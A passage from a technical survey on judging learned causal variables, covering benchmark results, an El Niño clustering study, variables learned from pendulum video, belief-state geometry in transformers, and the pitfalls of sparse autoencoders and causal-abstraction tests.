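| CITRIS | A time series and a record of which input someone intervened on | $R^2$ 0.092 | $R^2$ 0.120 |

The contrastive method received 60,000 images, 10,000 from each of six environments. On simulated images, its causal graph differed from the correct one by two arrows. On real images, the graph differed by 7.6 arrows on average and varied greatly from one training run to the next.

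Gamella and colleagues blame noise. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors add errors, and the filters change the strength of both, so the noise is not simply added to a clean image. This is plausible, but the simulated images also differ from real ones because they came from a small neural network that only approximates the camera. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would have tested the explanation more directly.

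The multiview method looks for what two sets of measurements have in common. It recovered the three colors from the camera images and the light sensors. It should have found a filter's angle even more easily, because one set of measurements recorded that angle almost perfectly, but the part of the network that processed images failed to extract it. The images did contain the information, because a network with the same architecture could extract the angles when it was trained on the correct answers.

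CITRIS failed on both kinds of data. The $R^2$ of 0.092 or 0.120 measures how well each learned variable matches the factor it should represent, and the strongest match with a wrong factor was above 0.6. Gamella and colleagues left out a step from the original CITRIS experiments that used the true factors to choose among trained models. This was fair, since nobody would have the true factors in a real application, but it made the test harder than the one CITRIS had passed.

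These failures are serious because the system is simple, the researchers matched each method's assumptions about the causes, and they first checked their code on the kinds of synthetic data used in the original papers. They can't rule out that the multiview method and CITRIS would have worked with a different network or more data. They also emphasize that only failure is informative here, because a method that works in the tunnel might not work on anything more complicated.

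### The control knobs are also a choice

The tunnel has real physics, but people still decided what its knobs would control. Apart from a small leak of light, the filters scale the brightness of the image by

$$\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2),$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their angles. Turning both filters by 30 degrees in the same direction leaves this factor unchanged. Someone who wants a brighter picture therefore cares about the difference between the angles, which does not appear in the answer key. Each separate angle shows up mainly in faint reflections around the edge of the image.

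The builder could instead have fitted one knob that changes the difference between the filters' angles and another that turns both filters together. Suppose the two angles vary independently and by equal amounts, and a method finds the three colors, the difference between the angles and their sum. It has lost no information, but its MCC is $(3+2\times0.707)/5\approx0.88$. The contrastive method scored about the same on simulated images. We therefore can't tell from an MCC near 0.89 whether a method has made a mistake or has described the filters in another way.

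Later studies have mostly used the tunnel for other tasks, such as working out the causal graph when the variables are already given. This remains difficult even for such a simple device. *EML-CD* (2026) starts from six variables and tries to recover the arrows between them. Its most accurate version found two of the six true arrows and reported no false ones. Part of the difficulty is that a model that adds up the separate effects of the two angles cannot represent the squared cosine of their difference. In *CausalArena* (2026), a standard algorithm called GIES, which used both observations and interventions, found 72 percent of the true arrows, but only 42 percent of the arrows it reported were correct.

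Two other studies use the tunnel to test prediction. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses data from other conditions to predict a light sensor's reading when someone intervenes on the red light, with the filter angles hidden. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) trains classifiers in two environments and tests them in a third. Good results on either task would not show that a method had recovered the five inputs from images.

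### CausalVerse

Simulations can cover far more situations than one device. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 simulated scenes. The scenes include falling objects, robots, traffic and people in rooms, and most have between three and roughly 100 causal variables. The researchers used human expertise to choose the variables and causal structures, and they acknowledge that these structures may miss the complexity of real systems.

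The table shows average results for three kinds of image: a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and light bending as it enters another material.

| Method | MCC | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained on the answers | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The first row shows that the images contain the information needed to recover the variables. The next three methods kept most of that information, as their $R^2$ shows, but did not separate it into the designers' variables. This is unsurprising for contrastive learning and multiview, which are designed to recover blocks of variables. On two sets of videos, five time-series methods had MCCs of only 0.17 to 0.25.

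Chen and colleagues deliberately ran these tests on data that broke the methods' assumptions. For example, the sufficient change method needs at least $2n+1$ conditions to recover $n$ changing variables, but it had only four. When the researchers generated a new version of the spring scene with enough conditions, the method's MCC clearly improved. When they gave it wrong condition labels for images of people indoors, its $R^2$ fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average.

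The method did better when its assumptions held, which supports the theory in one respect. The results are less encouraging for anyone with a new dataset, who may not know how many variables are changing or whether the labels are right. CausalVerse also lacks the sensor noise that probably made the contrastive method fail in the tunnel.

### Testing explanations by intervention

A proposed high-level model can also be judged by whether it makes correct predictions, rather than by comparing its variables with known ones. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* tests more than 30 ways of measuring this. Méloux and colleagues assembled ten systems with widely accepted high-level explanations, including a gas, predators and their prey, a network of genes and a computer processor. For each system, they wrote the map from low-level to high-level variables by hand. They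 then made invalid versions by altering the model, the map or the conditions, and checked which metrics distinguished the valid versions from the invalid ones.

Metrics based on passive observation, input-output behavior or shared information did not do so reliably. The most successful metric was a new one, the causal abstraction error, which measures how far the high-level model and the detailed system disagree after matching interventions. Computing it also involves disturbing the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out, which should make no difference if the explanation is right.

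This last step catches explanations that omit a cause, an error that would otherwise go undetected. Suppose two switches control a hallway light, but an explanation includes only the first. As long as nobody touches the second switch, every experiment on the first will match the explanation. Flipping the second switch reveals the error. In six controlled tests, the new metric detected every invalid explanation, while versions without this step missed two. Interchange intervention accuracy, a popular metric for neural networks, detected only two of the six.

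Thirty interventions exposed most of the invalid explanations, but rare errors take more trials to find. If an explanation fails on one input in 100, finding a failure with 95 percent probability takes about 300 random trials.

The evidence for testing by intervention is strong, because the other metrics failed in exactly the cases where two mechanisms can only be told apart by intervening. This particular metric would have stronger support if other people had designed the tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest adding systems from other researchers and possibly running blind evaluations. They also warn that a sufficiently contrived map from low-level to high-level variables could still pass.

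Both descriptions of the resistor could pass such a test if each came with the right equations and the right translation of interventions. This removes the penalty for finding a different valid description, but the test cannot be used to choose between the two.

### Scoring what the variables are for

Researchers can also score a method on the task for which they want the variables. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) considers predicting the effects of actions stronger than any in the training data, such as a larger dose of a drug than researchers have tried. The actions influence latent variables, which produce the measurements and affect an outcome. If the actions influence the latent variables linearly and certain other conditions hold, recovering the latent variables up to an affine transformation (an invertible linear mixture plus a constant shift) is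 enough. The codes from the shed would therefore be good enough, because the function that predicts the outcome can undo the mixing.

Biologists have a similar task when they alter genes in cells. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) describes a model that predicts the combined effect of two changes after seeing each one separately. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) first tests recovery of known factors in rendered images, with an $R^2$ of 0.959, and then tests predictions about real cells, whose true factors are unknown.

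*CAUSAL3D* (2025) changes one learned variable, turns the result back into an image and checks whether the effects change too. For example, making a block heavier should deform the spring beneath it more. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* requires causal variables to respond to interventions, and this test comes closer to checking that. But some of the tested methods, such as CausalVAE, receive labels for the causal variables during training, so a good result would not show that they had discovered those variables.

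*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called T-MEX. For each code and factor, a statistical test checks whether the code still depends on that factor once all the other factors are known. T-MEX counts the results that don't match the intended pattern, so lower is better. With enough data, the shed's codes would have a T-MEX of 2, because each depends on a temperature that it shouldn't depend on.

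In a simulation, Yao and colleagues used learned codes to remove the influence of a confounder from an estimated causal effect.

| Model | $R^2$ for the confounder | Average T-MEX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.12 |
| Poorly trained | 0.667 | 1.18 |
| Well trained, then mixed with other variables | 0.939 | 2.00 |

The error in the estimated effect followed T-MEX closely but had no clear relation to $R^2$. Yao and colleagues then used videos from a randomized experiment on whether exposure to a chemical changed how often ants groomed. They trained 2,400 models to recognize grooming. Among those more than 80 percent accurate, models with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates of the effect than models with a T-MEX of 1.

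The ant result shows that accurate classifiers can still give biased causal estimates. T-MEX requires true values of the factors for at least some of the data, so someone must still choose and measure them. Joshi and colleagues also found that T-MEX can fail when codes are missing or outnumber the factors.

Predicting the effects of new interventions is the better test of whether variables are causally correct, because any valid description can do well on it. But it doesn't reliably show whether they are the variables people care about. A model could predict every reading in the shed from the mixed codes $c_1$ and $c_2$, but someone who wanted the outdoor temperature would still have to separate them.

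Agreement with human designers is relevant evidence for that purpose, even if it is weak evidence of causal correctness. But designers can use only factors that a computer can render or a machine can set, such as position, color and angle. The people in *CausalVerse* vary in pose, clothing and body shape, but rendering programs have no setting for whether a person is happy.

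## Discoveries in natural data with no answer key

The true variables behind natural phenomena such as storms and flames are unknown, so researchers can't score a method's variables against them. They can still compare the results with concepts specialists already use. The most detailed example involves El Niño, a recurring disruption of the Pacific climate.

### El Niño from maps of wind and water

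In ordinary years, winds from the east push surface water across the equatorial Pacific toward Indonesia, and cold water rises off South America. During El Niño this circulation weakens and the eastern Pacific warms. La Niña is the opposite phase. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's definition of El Niño requires the three-month average temperature in a rectangle of the central Pacific, called Niño 3.4, to be more than 0.5°C above normal. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) asked whether an algorithm would arrive at the same category without being given this definition or the dates of past events.

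The data consist of 13,140 pairs of maps, one pair for each day from 1979 to 2014. Each map has 495 values and covers a band along the equator from New Guinea to South America. One map in each pair shows the west-to-east wind near the surface and the other shows sea-surface temperature, both averaged over a week. The maps are reanalysis data, meaning that a climate model fitted to the available measurements filled in the gaps.

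First, a neural network learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map. A clustering algorithm then sorted the wind maps into four classes according to these predictions, so two very different wind patterns could share a class if their predicted temperatures were the same. Next, the researchers measured each temperature map's distance from its near neighbors among the maps that had occurred with each wind class. A short distance meant that such temperatures were common with that wind class. This gave four numbers for each temperature map, and clustering those numbers produced four temperature classes.

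Predicting only the average water temperature is a simplification, because a wind pattern that went with very warm water half the time and very cold water the other half would look the same as one that always went with water of average temperature.

The table shows how often each temperature class occurred with each wind class. The wind directions are relative to the average.

| Wind class | Cold American coast | El Niño | La Niña | Warm American coast |
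| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The researchers chose the names afterwards by checking each class against the Niño 3.4 temperatures. In the class they called El Niño, about 75 percent of the maps were more than 0.5°C above normal and about 25 percent were more than 1.5°C above. In the La Niña class, about 85 percent were more than 0.5°C below normal and about half were more than 1.5°C below. (Another passage in the paper puts the share of strong events above 50 percent for both classes.)

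These percentages measure how pure each class is, not how many El Niño weeks it includes. A class that held only the ten most extreme weeks would be perfectly pure by this measure. When Chalupka and colleagues raised the number of classes toward 16, purity rose slowly while the El Niño class shrank to smaller and smaller subsets of its original weeks.

Two comparisons support the result. When the researchers shuffled the dates so that winds no longer matched temperatures, all four wind classes predicted the same temperatures and no class resembled El Niño. K-means, an ordinary clustering method, never produced purer El Niño or La Niña classes than the researchers' method did.

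The second comparison, however, may overstate the method's advantage. The paper doesn't describe removing the normal seasonal cycle from the maps, so k-means may have grouped them largely by time of year. Clustering departures from the seasonal average would have been a stronger baseline.

### What people chose, and whether the result is causal

People chose the region, paired wind with temperature, used no time delay between them, and chose the number of classes and their names. Climate scientists already describe El Niño in terms of winds and temperatures in the equatorial Pacific, so people applied the algorithm where a pattern was already known. Chalupka and colleagues call the choice of four classes "rather arbitrary", and two or three were too few to isolate El Niño. The algorithm grouped the maps into classes. The results on shuffled data show that the human choices alone would not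 have produced El Niño.

The resulting partition is observational, not causal. Nobody intervened on the wind, and the wind and the sea's temperature affect each other, whereas the Causal Coarsening Theorem assumes there is no such feedback. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge this but also write that two wind maps in the same class are guaranteed to have the same effect. That doesn't follow, because of the feedback and because the algorithm groups maps whose predicted averages are close but not necessarily equal.

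One proposed test is to force the winds in a detailed climate model and count how often El Niño follows. This would test the causal claim, at least within the model. More daily maps would help less than one might expect, because El Niño returns every three to seven years, so 36 years of data contain only about 5 to 12 cycles.

### A preference for 26°C

In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson ran both the original method and their pragmatic version on the same maps. The original method again gave four wind patterns, but they paired some with different temperatures. For example, they associate easterly winds south of the equator with slightly warm water, whereas in the table above those winds go with cold water three times out of four.

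For the pragmatic version they imagined an agent who wants the sea to be 26°C. If we restore a minus sign that the printed formula lacks, the utility of a temperature $y$, rounded to one decimal place, is

$$u(y)=-1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.02\pi}}\,e^{-(y-26)^2/0.02}.$$

This is about 3.0 at 26.0°C, 1.4 at 26.1°C and −0.5 at 26.2°C. The researchers again asked for four classes, but only one wind pattern stood out, an extreme version of the westerly pattern associated with El Niño. They conclude that this agent strongly dislikes El Niño and cares little about other weather.

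The formula makes that reading doubtful, because the utility is almost exactly −1 at both 26.5°C and 31°C. The utility depends on how much of the sea is within a fifth of a degree of 26°C, not on how hot the rest becomes. The re-analysis does show that the classes change with the goal. A utility function based on droughts or fish catches would have been a better test of whether human interests single out El Niño.

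### Job training, newspapers and redlining

In *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, Jingzhou Huang, Jiuyao Lu and Alexander Tolbert applied causal feature learning to three datasets, choosing the number of classes themselves. The first dataset comes from the National Supported Work program, which randomly assigned people to job training. The algorithm grouped participants by age, education and whether they received training, and the effect was the change in their income.

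When there were two classes, the first contained mostly younger people who had received training, and the second contained mostly older people who had not. Participants under 20 tended to fall in the first class whether or not they had received training, which suggests that training made little difference to them. The results of a conventional regression were consistent with this. The estimated effect of training was −$410 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) for people of average age or younger and about $2,480 for older people.

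This finding is useful, but the regression used the same participants as the clustering, so it isn't an independent check. Age wasn't randomized either, so the difference between age groups may reflect something else that varies with age. Some of the classes were also unstable. When the researchers didn't bin income changes, a group of mostly untrained people kept appearing as the number of classes changed. But when they did, a class with no trained people appeared for only 2 of the 13 bin counts they tried.

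The second dataset comes from an experiment that gave 3,347 people a free subscription to the liberal *Washington Post*, the conservative *Washington Times* or neither. The researchers replaced details such as age, gender and voting history with class labels and re-estimated the effect on political views. They report that each newspaper moved readers toward its own politics, but none of the effects was statistically significant. The estimate for the *Times* ranged from −0.002 to 0.011, with a standard error of about 0.047. The new estimates are similar to the original ones, but that is little evidence for the classes, because random assignment makes the comparison fair whichever background details the analyst adjusts for.

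The third dataset concerns redlining, the historical practice of grading neighborhoods as risky for mortgages. The researchers matched 487 census tracts where a redlining score had risen with similar tracts where it had not. They found no statistically significant effect on poverty or house values, and the classes did not separate the two kinds of tract. One motivation for the paper was to find out whether attributes such as race and gender can be treated as macro-variables. The researchers did not construct such a variable in any of the three applications, so that question remains open.

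### Counting state variables from video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, tried to find the variables of a physical system from video alone. Kramer describes the method in *Learning state variables for physical systems*. A neural network learns to predict the next frames and summarizes each moment as a long list of numbers. A second algorithm treats each list as a point and uses the distances between neighboring points to estimate how many numbers are necessary. For example, if the points lie on a curved surface, doubling the search radius finds about four times as many neighbors, which indicates two dimensions. Another network then compresses each list to the estimated number of variables.

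Describing the state of a double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another, takes four variables: the angle and angular velocity of each arm. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the method estimated 4.7. When the researchers examined a set of four learned variables, two loosely matched the angles of the arms. They compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match, even though the four variables together gave good predictions.

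Each time the researchers restarted the program, it produced different variables, but always the same number of them. Hod Lipson, who directed the work, takes this as a sign that there are alternative ways to describe the universe. A simpler reading is that the method has no unique answer. Any invertible recoding of the four textbook variables contains the same information, and nothing in the method favors the textbook version. Kramer adds that the learned variables have no units and that an expert must still interpret them.

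The number of variables should at least stay the same after recoding. In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, Zhang and Lipson (2024) re-ran the original method and compared it with a new one.

| System | Known number | Original report | Re-run | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Inflatable "air dancer" | Unknown | 8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
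| Lava lamp | Unknown | 8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Fire | Unknown | 24 | 10.4 | 8.0 |

The original estimates for the three unknown systems therefore look unreliable. This is a more serious problem than unfamiliar variables, because two correct descriptions of a system can use different variables but should use the same number.

Zhang and Lipson's method favors variables that change smoothly over time and obey simple laws. For a single pendulum, this raised the learned variables' mutual information with the textbook variables, angle and angular velocity, from 0.48 to 0.68. For the double pendulum, the increase was only from 1.35 to 1.39, which is within the variation between runs. One variable learned for the single pendulum depended only on the arm's angle, but in a form no physicist would choose: roughly a constant, plus a multiple of the sine of the angle, plus a sine of twice the angle whose amplitude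 also varied with the angle. A preference for smoothness also suits pendulums better than it suits the many everyday concepts that change abruptly, such as whether a lamp is on.

### Recent cases from climate science and biology

Spuler, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling regional impacts of joint teleconnections using causal representation learning*, studied how distant oceans affect the October-to-December rains in East Africa. Their network summarizes temperatures in the tropical Pacific with one number, temperatures in the Indian Ocean with another, and the rainfall pattern with two. The researchers fixed the causal graph in advance, with the Pacific affecting the Indian Ocean and both affecting the rain.

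They first trained the network on retrospective forecasts for 1981 to 2023. The Pacific variable resembled El Niño, and the Indian Ocean variable resembled the Indian Ocean Dipole, a contrast between warm and cold parts of that ocean. Together, the two variables predicted rainfall patterns with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the better of two methods based on standard climate indices. Unlike the pendulum variables, they were also nearly the same in every training run, partly because one number can reconstruct a whole ocean well only if it tracks the dominant pattern.

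The researchers then held the Indian Ocean variable at its neutral value and varied the Pacific one. El Niño made the coast slightly wetter and the interior slightly drier. MacLeod and colleagues had found the same split in 2021 by changing ocean temperatures in an earlier version of the same forecasting model. Their result is the strongest causal evidence among these studies because they intervened, though only on a simulated climate.

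When Spuler and colleagues retrained the network on reanalysis data, the split disappeared. In the new results, El Niño brought slightly more rain to inland areas of Kenya, Uganda and northern Tanzania. They suggest the forecasting model is biased. Too little data could also explain the difference, since there were only 43 rainy seasons and the correlation fell to 0.27 in the years held out for testing.

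Other climate studies rely more on whether the results look reasonable. *Deep Clustering for Climate* (2026) reports regional climate states that follow the seasons and respond to El Niño in physically plausible ways. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) divides climate data into geographical regions and proposes plausible links between distant ones. Plausibility is a weak test because it favors results that match what experts already believe. It also can't always be applied. In the road traffic application in *Learning General Causal Structures with Hidden Dynamic Process for Climate Analysis* (2025), the researchers had no physical evidence about the latent variables and left interpreting them to future work.

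In biology, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes splitting the internal activity of a trained vision network into separate features. On ecological images, some features matched anatomical parts, although the researchers supplied no part labels. Others matched traits that biologists already use for diagnosis. The researchers describe this as rediscovery and hope to find new traits later.

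### How to read a match or a mismatch

The El Niño result is evidence that the category is more than a convention, since a search based on how winds and temperatures are related produced a similar category. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had searched many regions and pairs of measurements, or had said beforehand what would count as failure. Official definitions of El Niño have also changed over time, and some climate scientists distinguish several types, so there is no fixed human concept to compare the result with.

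A match also doesn't establish causation, since the barometer reading is a familiar human concept too.

A mismatch is harder to interpret because it could mean an error, a recoding of familiar variables or a real discovery. Variables that change with every restart, like those for the double pendulum, are probably recodings. An unfamiliar variable would deserve more attention if it appeared in every run and interventions on it had the predicted effects. None of these studies reports a new variable that passed both tests.

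A variable can be well known and causally important without being the one people need. In 2015, aid organizations in Somalia and Kenya prepared for floods because of a strong El Niño. As Spuler and colleagues recount, the rains were lighter and patchier than forecast, partly because Indian Ocean temperatures departed less from normal than expected. Although El Niño was real, the organizations needed to know how much rain would fall.

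## Variables found inside trained neural networks

Researchers designed the methods in earlier sections to find high-level variables, whereas a language model learns only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model may still learn to represent variables that a theorist or an ordinary person would name. To show that it represents such a variable, an analyst must decode the variable from the network's activity, show that the network uses it, and show that it matches what people mean by its name.

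### What a good predictor has to track

The cleanest tests use a hidden Markov model, which prints tokens while moving between states that the observer can't see. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. (The name is technical and doesn't imply that a network believes anything.) If $\eta$ is the current belief state and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of printing token $x$ while moving between each pair of states, then seeing $x$ changes the belief state to

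$$\eta'=\frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One simple process prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point initially assigns equal probability to each of the three positions in the cycle.

| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
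| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

All three belief states give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for the token after that. Training a network only to predict the next token therefore still favors representing them separately, because the difference affects the prediction one step later. Belief states that keep recurring correspond to the causal states of computational mechanics.

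### A fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on processes of this kind. The process they chose has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and together these points form a fractal. Each layer of a transformer reads and adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. The researchers calculated the fractal in advance, then used linear regression to look for it in the 64 numbers of the final residual stream. A two-dimensional projection of those numbers closely reproduced it.

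The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in the remaining data when the regression was fitted to only 20 percent of it. Shuffling which belief state was paired with which input collapsed the picture to a point, so the fractal did not appear merely because the regression was fitted to targets with that shape.

A second process had 36 belief states, many with identical next-token forecasts. Distances in the network matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token forecasts. The whole arrangement of belief states appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

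This is strong evidence that a theory can predict what an analyst will be able to decode. Good prediction alone doesn't guarantee a linear copy of the belief states, because a hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without one. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks used the belief states.

### Does the network use what an analyst can decode?

A high decoding score can reflect information already in the input rather than anything the network learned. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and decoded the belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.78 to 0.93. Decoding from untrained transformers worked about as well, and so did a regression on the last four tokens. A random network still passes on its input in scrambled form, and for these processes a few recent tokens were nearly enough to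 determine the belief state.

A probe, a simple model that decodes a variable from activations, can also find the wrong copy of that variable. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that probes sometimes found faint directions that tracked the belief state but had little effect on the output. Fitting the map in the opposite direction, from belief states to activations, was crucial for successful interventions.

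In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this direction of fitting on six openly available language models. They prompted each language model with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. For each pairing of language model and hidden Markov model, the best layer gave an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. They then overwrote the activations at the last ten letters with those for a different belief state, and the language models' predictions shifted to match it. Inserting a random belief state did not produce the same shift.

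So the models' output depends on these activations. But a belief state includes the next-token forecast, and that part alone could account for the shift. Whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions is unresolved. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could already predict well.

A network can sometimes predict well without belief states. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model and found that it relied on a short window of recent tokens. Its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. When they compared 12 pretrained language models with standard algorithms on 75 processes, no single algorithm matched the models' behavior in every case. They also found information in early layers that later computation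 did not use.

A failed intervention is not conclusive either. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) notes that other layers and positions can undo a change to a single layer or position.

Nobody knows the true hidden process behind ordinary text, so the evidence there is much more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues in large pretrained models. Only one group of features passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

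### One big variable or several small ones

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer would track independent processes jointly, as causal states do, or separately, as people would. They ran five hidden processes at once and merged their outputs into one of 432 tokens, so the data had no labels for the separate processes. Tracking the processes jointly takes $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, compared with $5\times2=10$ for tracking them separately.

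After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations. By this measure, describing the processes separately predicted 10 dimensions, and describing them jointly predicted 135. Each process also had its own set of directions in the activations, nearly perpendicular to those of the other processes.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the separate description lose information. The networks still compressed to about 10 dimensions early in training. With heavier noise, they later used more dimensions, which improved their predictions. This suggests a bias toward separate parts, at least in small networks trained on artificial data. But "parts" means processes that are independent given the tokens. People's concepts often aren't independent in this way, so a network might divide happiness and health quite differently than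 we do.

### Sparse autoencoders

When nobody knows which variables to look for, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. It approximates each activation vector $a$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_j$, with most weights $f_j$ equal to zero. A common version minimizes

$$\Big\|a-\sum_j f_j d_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j |f_j|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using more features. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

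The same activations can be decomposed into different sets of interpretable features. Suppose a network has four perpendicular directions of length 1, for "happy", "sad", "dog" and "cat", and the activation for a text about a happy dog is the sum of two of them. A dictionary of these four directions describes the text with two weights of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with one direction of length 1 for each combination, such as "happy dog", needs a single weight of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly and are easy to label. The method selects "happy dog" because its penalty is lower, although someone who cares about happiness would want it separate from the animal.

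*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the impossibility results for unsupervised learning. Paired texts in which concepts change can make the features identifiable, but if sentiment and topic always change together, there is no guarantee that they can be separated. The paper also points out that automatic labeling can give high scores even to random structure.

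A good label also does not show that a feature is causal. If a feature is active whenever a chatbot refuses a request, an earlier layer could be causing both the feature and the refusal, as in the barometer example. If changing the feature alters the refusal rate, the experiment supports a claim about the effect of that change on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues stress that it does not show that the feature is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

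### When any network matches any algorithm

Another approach starts with a proposed algorithm and tests whether it is a causal abstraction of the network. The analyst learns an alignment map, an invertible function that transforms the activations so that each variable in the algorithm corresponds to one part of the result. The analyst then runs the network on two inputs and copies the part for one variable from the second run into the first. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts for enough pairs of inputs, the algorithm counts as a good match for the network.

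Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
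- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.

Since each activation identifies its input, a complex enough map can in effect look up the input, run the algorithm itself and pick an activation that gives the required answer. The map then performs all the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues found that an algorithm can be matched to a network that can't do the task. In their example, a model reads a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable for the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. A linear map came close to a perfect match only once the largest model was fully trained. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences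 used names absent from the map's training data.

Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the claim somewhat informative again, and so does testing on new names. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and a later result shows that linearity isn't enough.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model in which one direction $g$ records whether a sentence's subject is masculine ($-1$) or feminine ($+1$), and another, $n$, makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Gender has no effect on the verb. Suppose an analyst describes the activations with the coordinates $u=g$ and $v=n-g$. For "the man", $g=n=-1$, so $v=0$. Copying $u=+1$ from "the woman" while holding $v$ at 0 changes $n=u+v$ to $+1$. The verb becomes plural, which wrongly suggests that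 the model makes verbs plural for women.

The problem comes from what the intervention holds fixed. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. They also found such a map for the gender example in a real model, Pythia-1B.

Their more worrying case is addition, because the proposed variable is plausible, since a person adding 27 and 64 carries a 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, a map slightly more flexible than a rotation identified an apparent "carry" variable that changed the tens digit as predicted. Yet removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The simplest explanation is that the model doesn't normally add this way, though it may have compensated for the loss.

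| Check | What it helps to rule out | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow only simple maps | A map that runs the algorithm itself | Parasite features |
| Test on new kinds of input | Memorized matches | A parasite that works on the new inputs too |
| Repeat the test on an untrained network | Structure that comes from the input or the map | A parasite that exploits trained directions |
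| Remove the variable and rerun the task | Variables the network doesn't need | Other parts of the network may compensate |

A claim that passes all four checks deserves much more confidence than one based only on a high matching score. High-level models learned from data, like those of Saulus and colleagues, need the same checks.

### Do networks agree with each other, and with people?

Variables that appear in many networks are less likely to be accidents of one training run. For example, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that belief-state geometry appears in recurrent networks as well as transformers. The preference for separate parts carried over less completely and became less clear in larger recurrent networks.

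The broadest claim of this kind comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024), which tested whether two networks place the same items close together. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones resembled each other more. Language models also became more similar to vision models as they improved, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a strong match. A score that low leaves room for large differences. Even when two networks place the same items close together, they may not share variables, because many different sets of coordinates can describe the same arrangement of points. Unlike the theorems on natural latents, these scores don't guarantee that one network's variables translate into another's.

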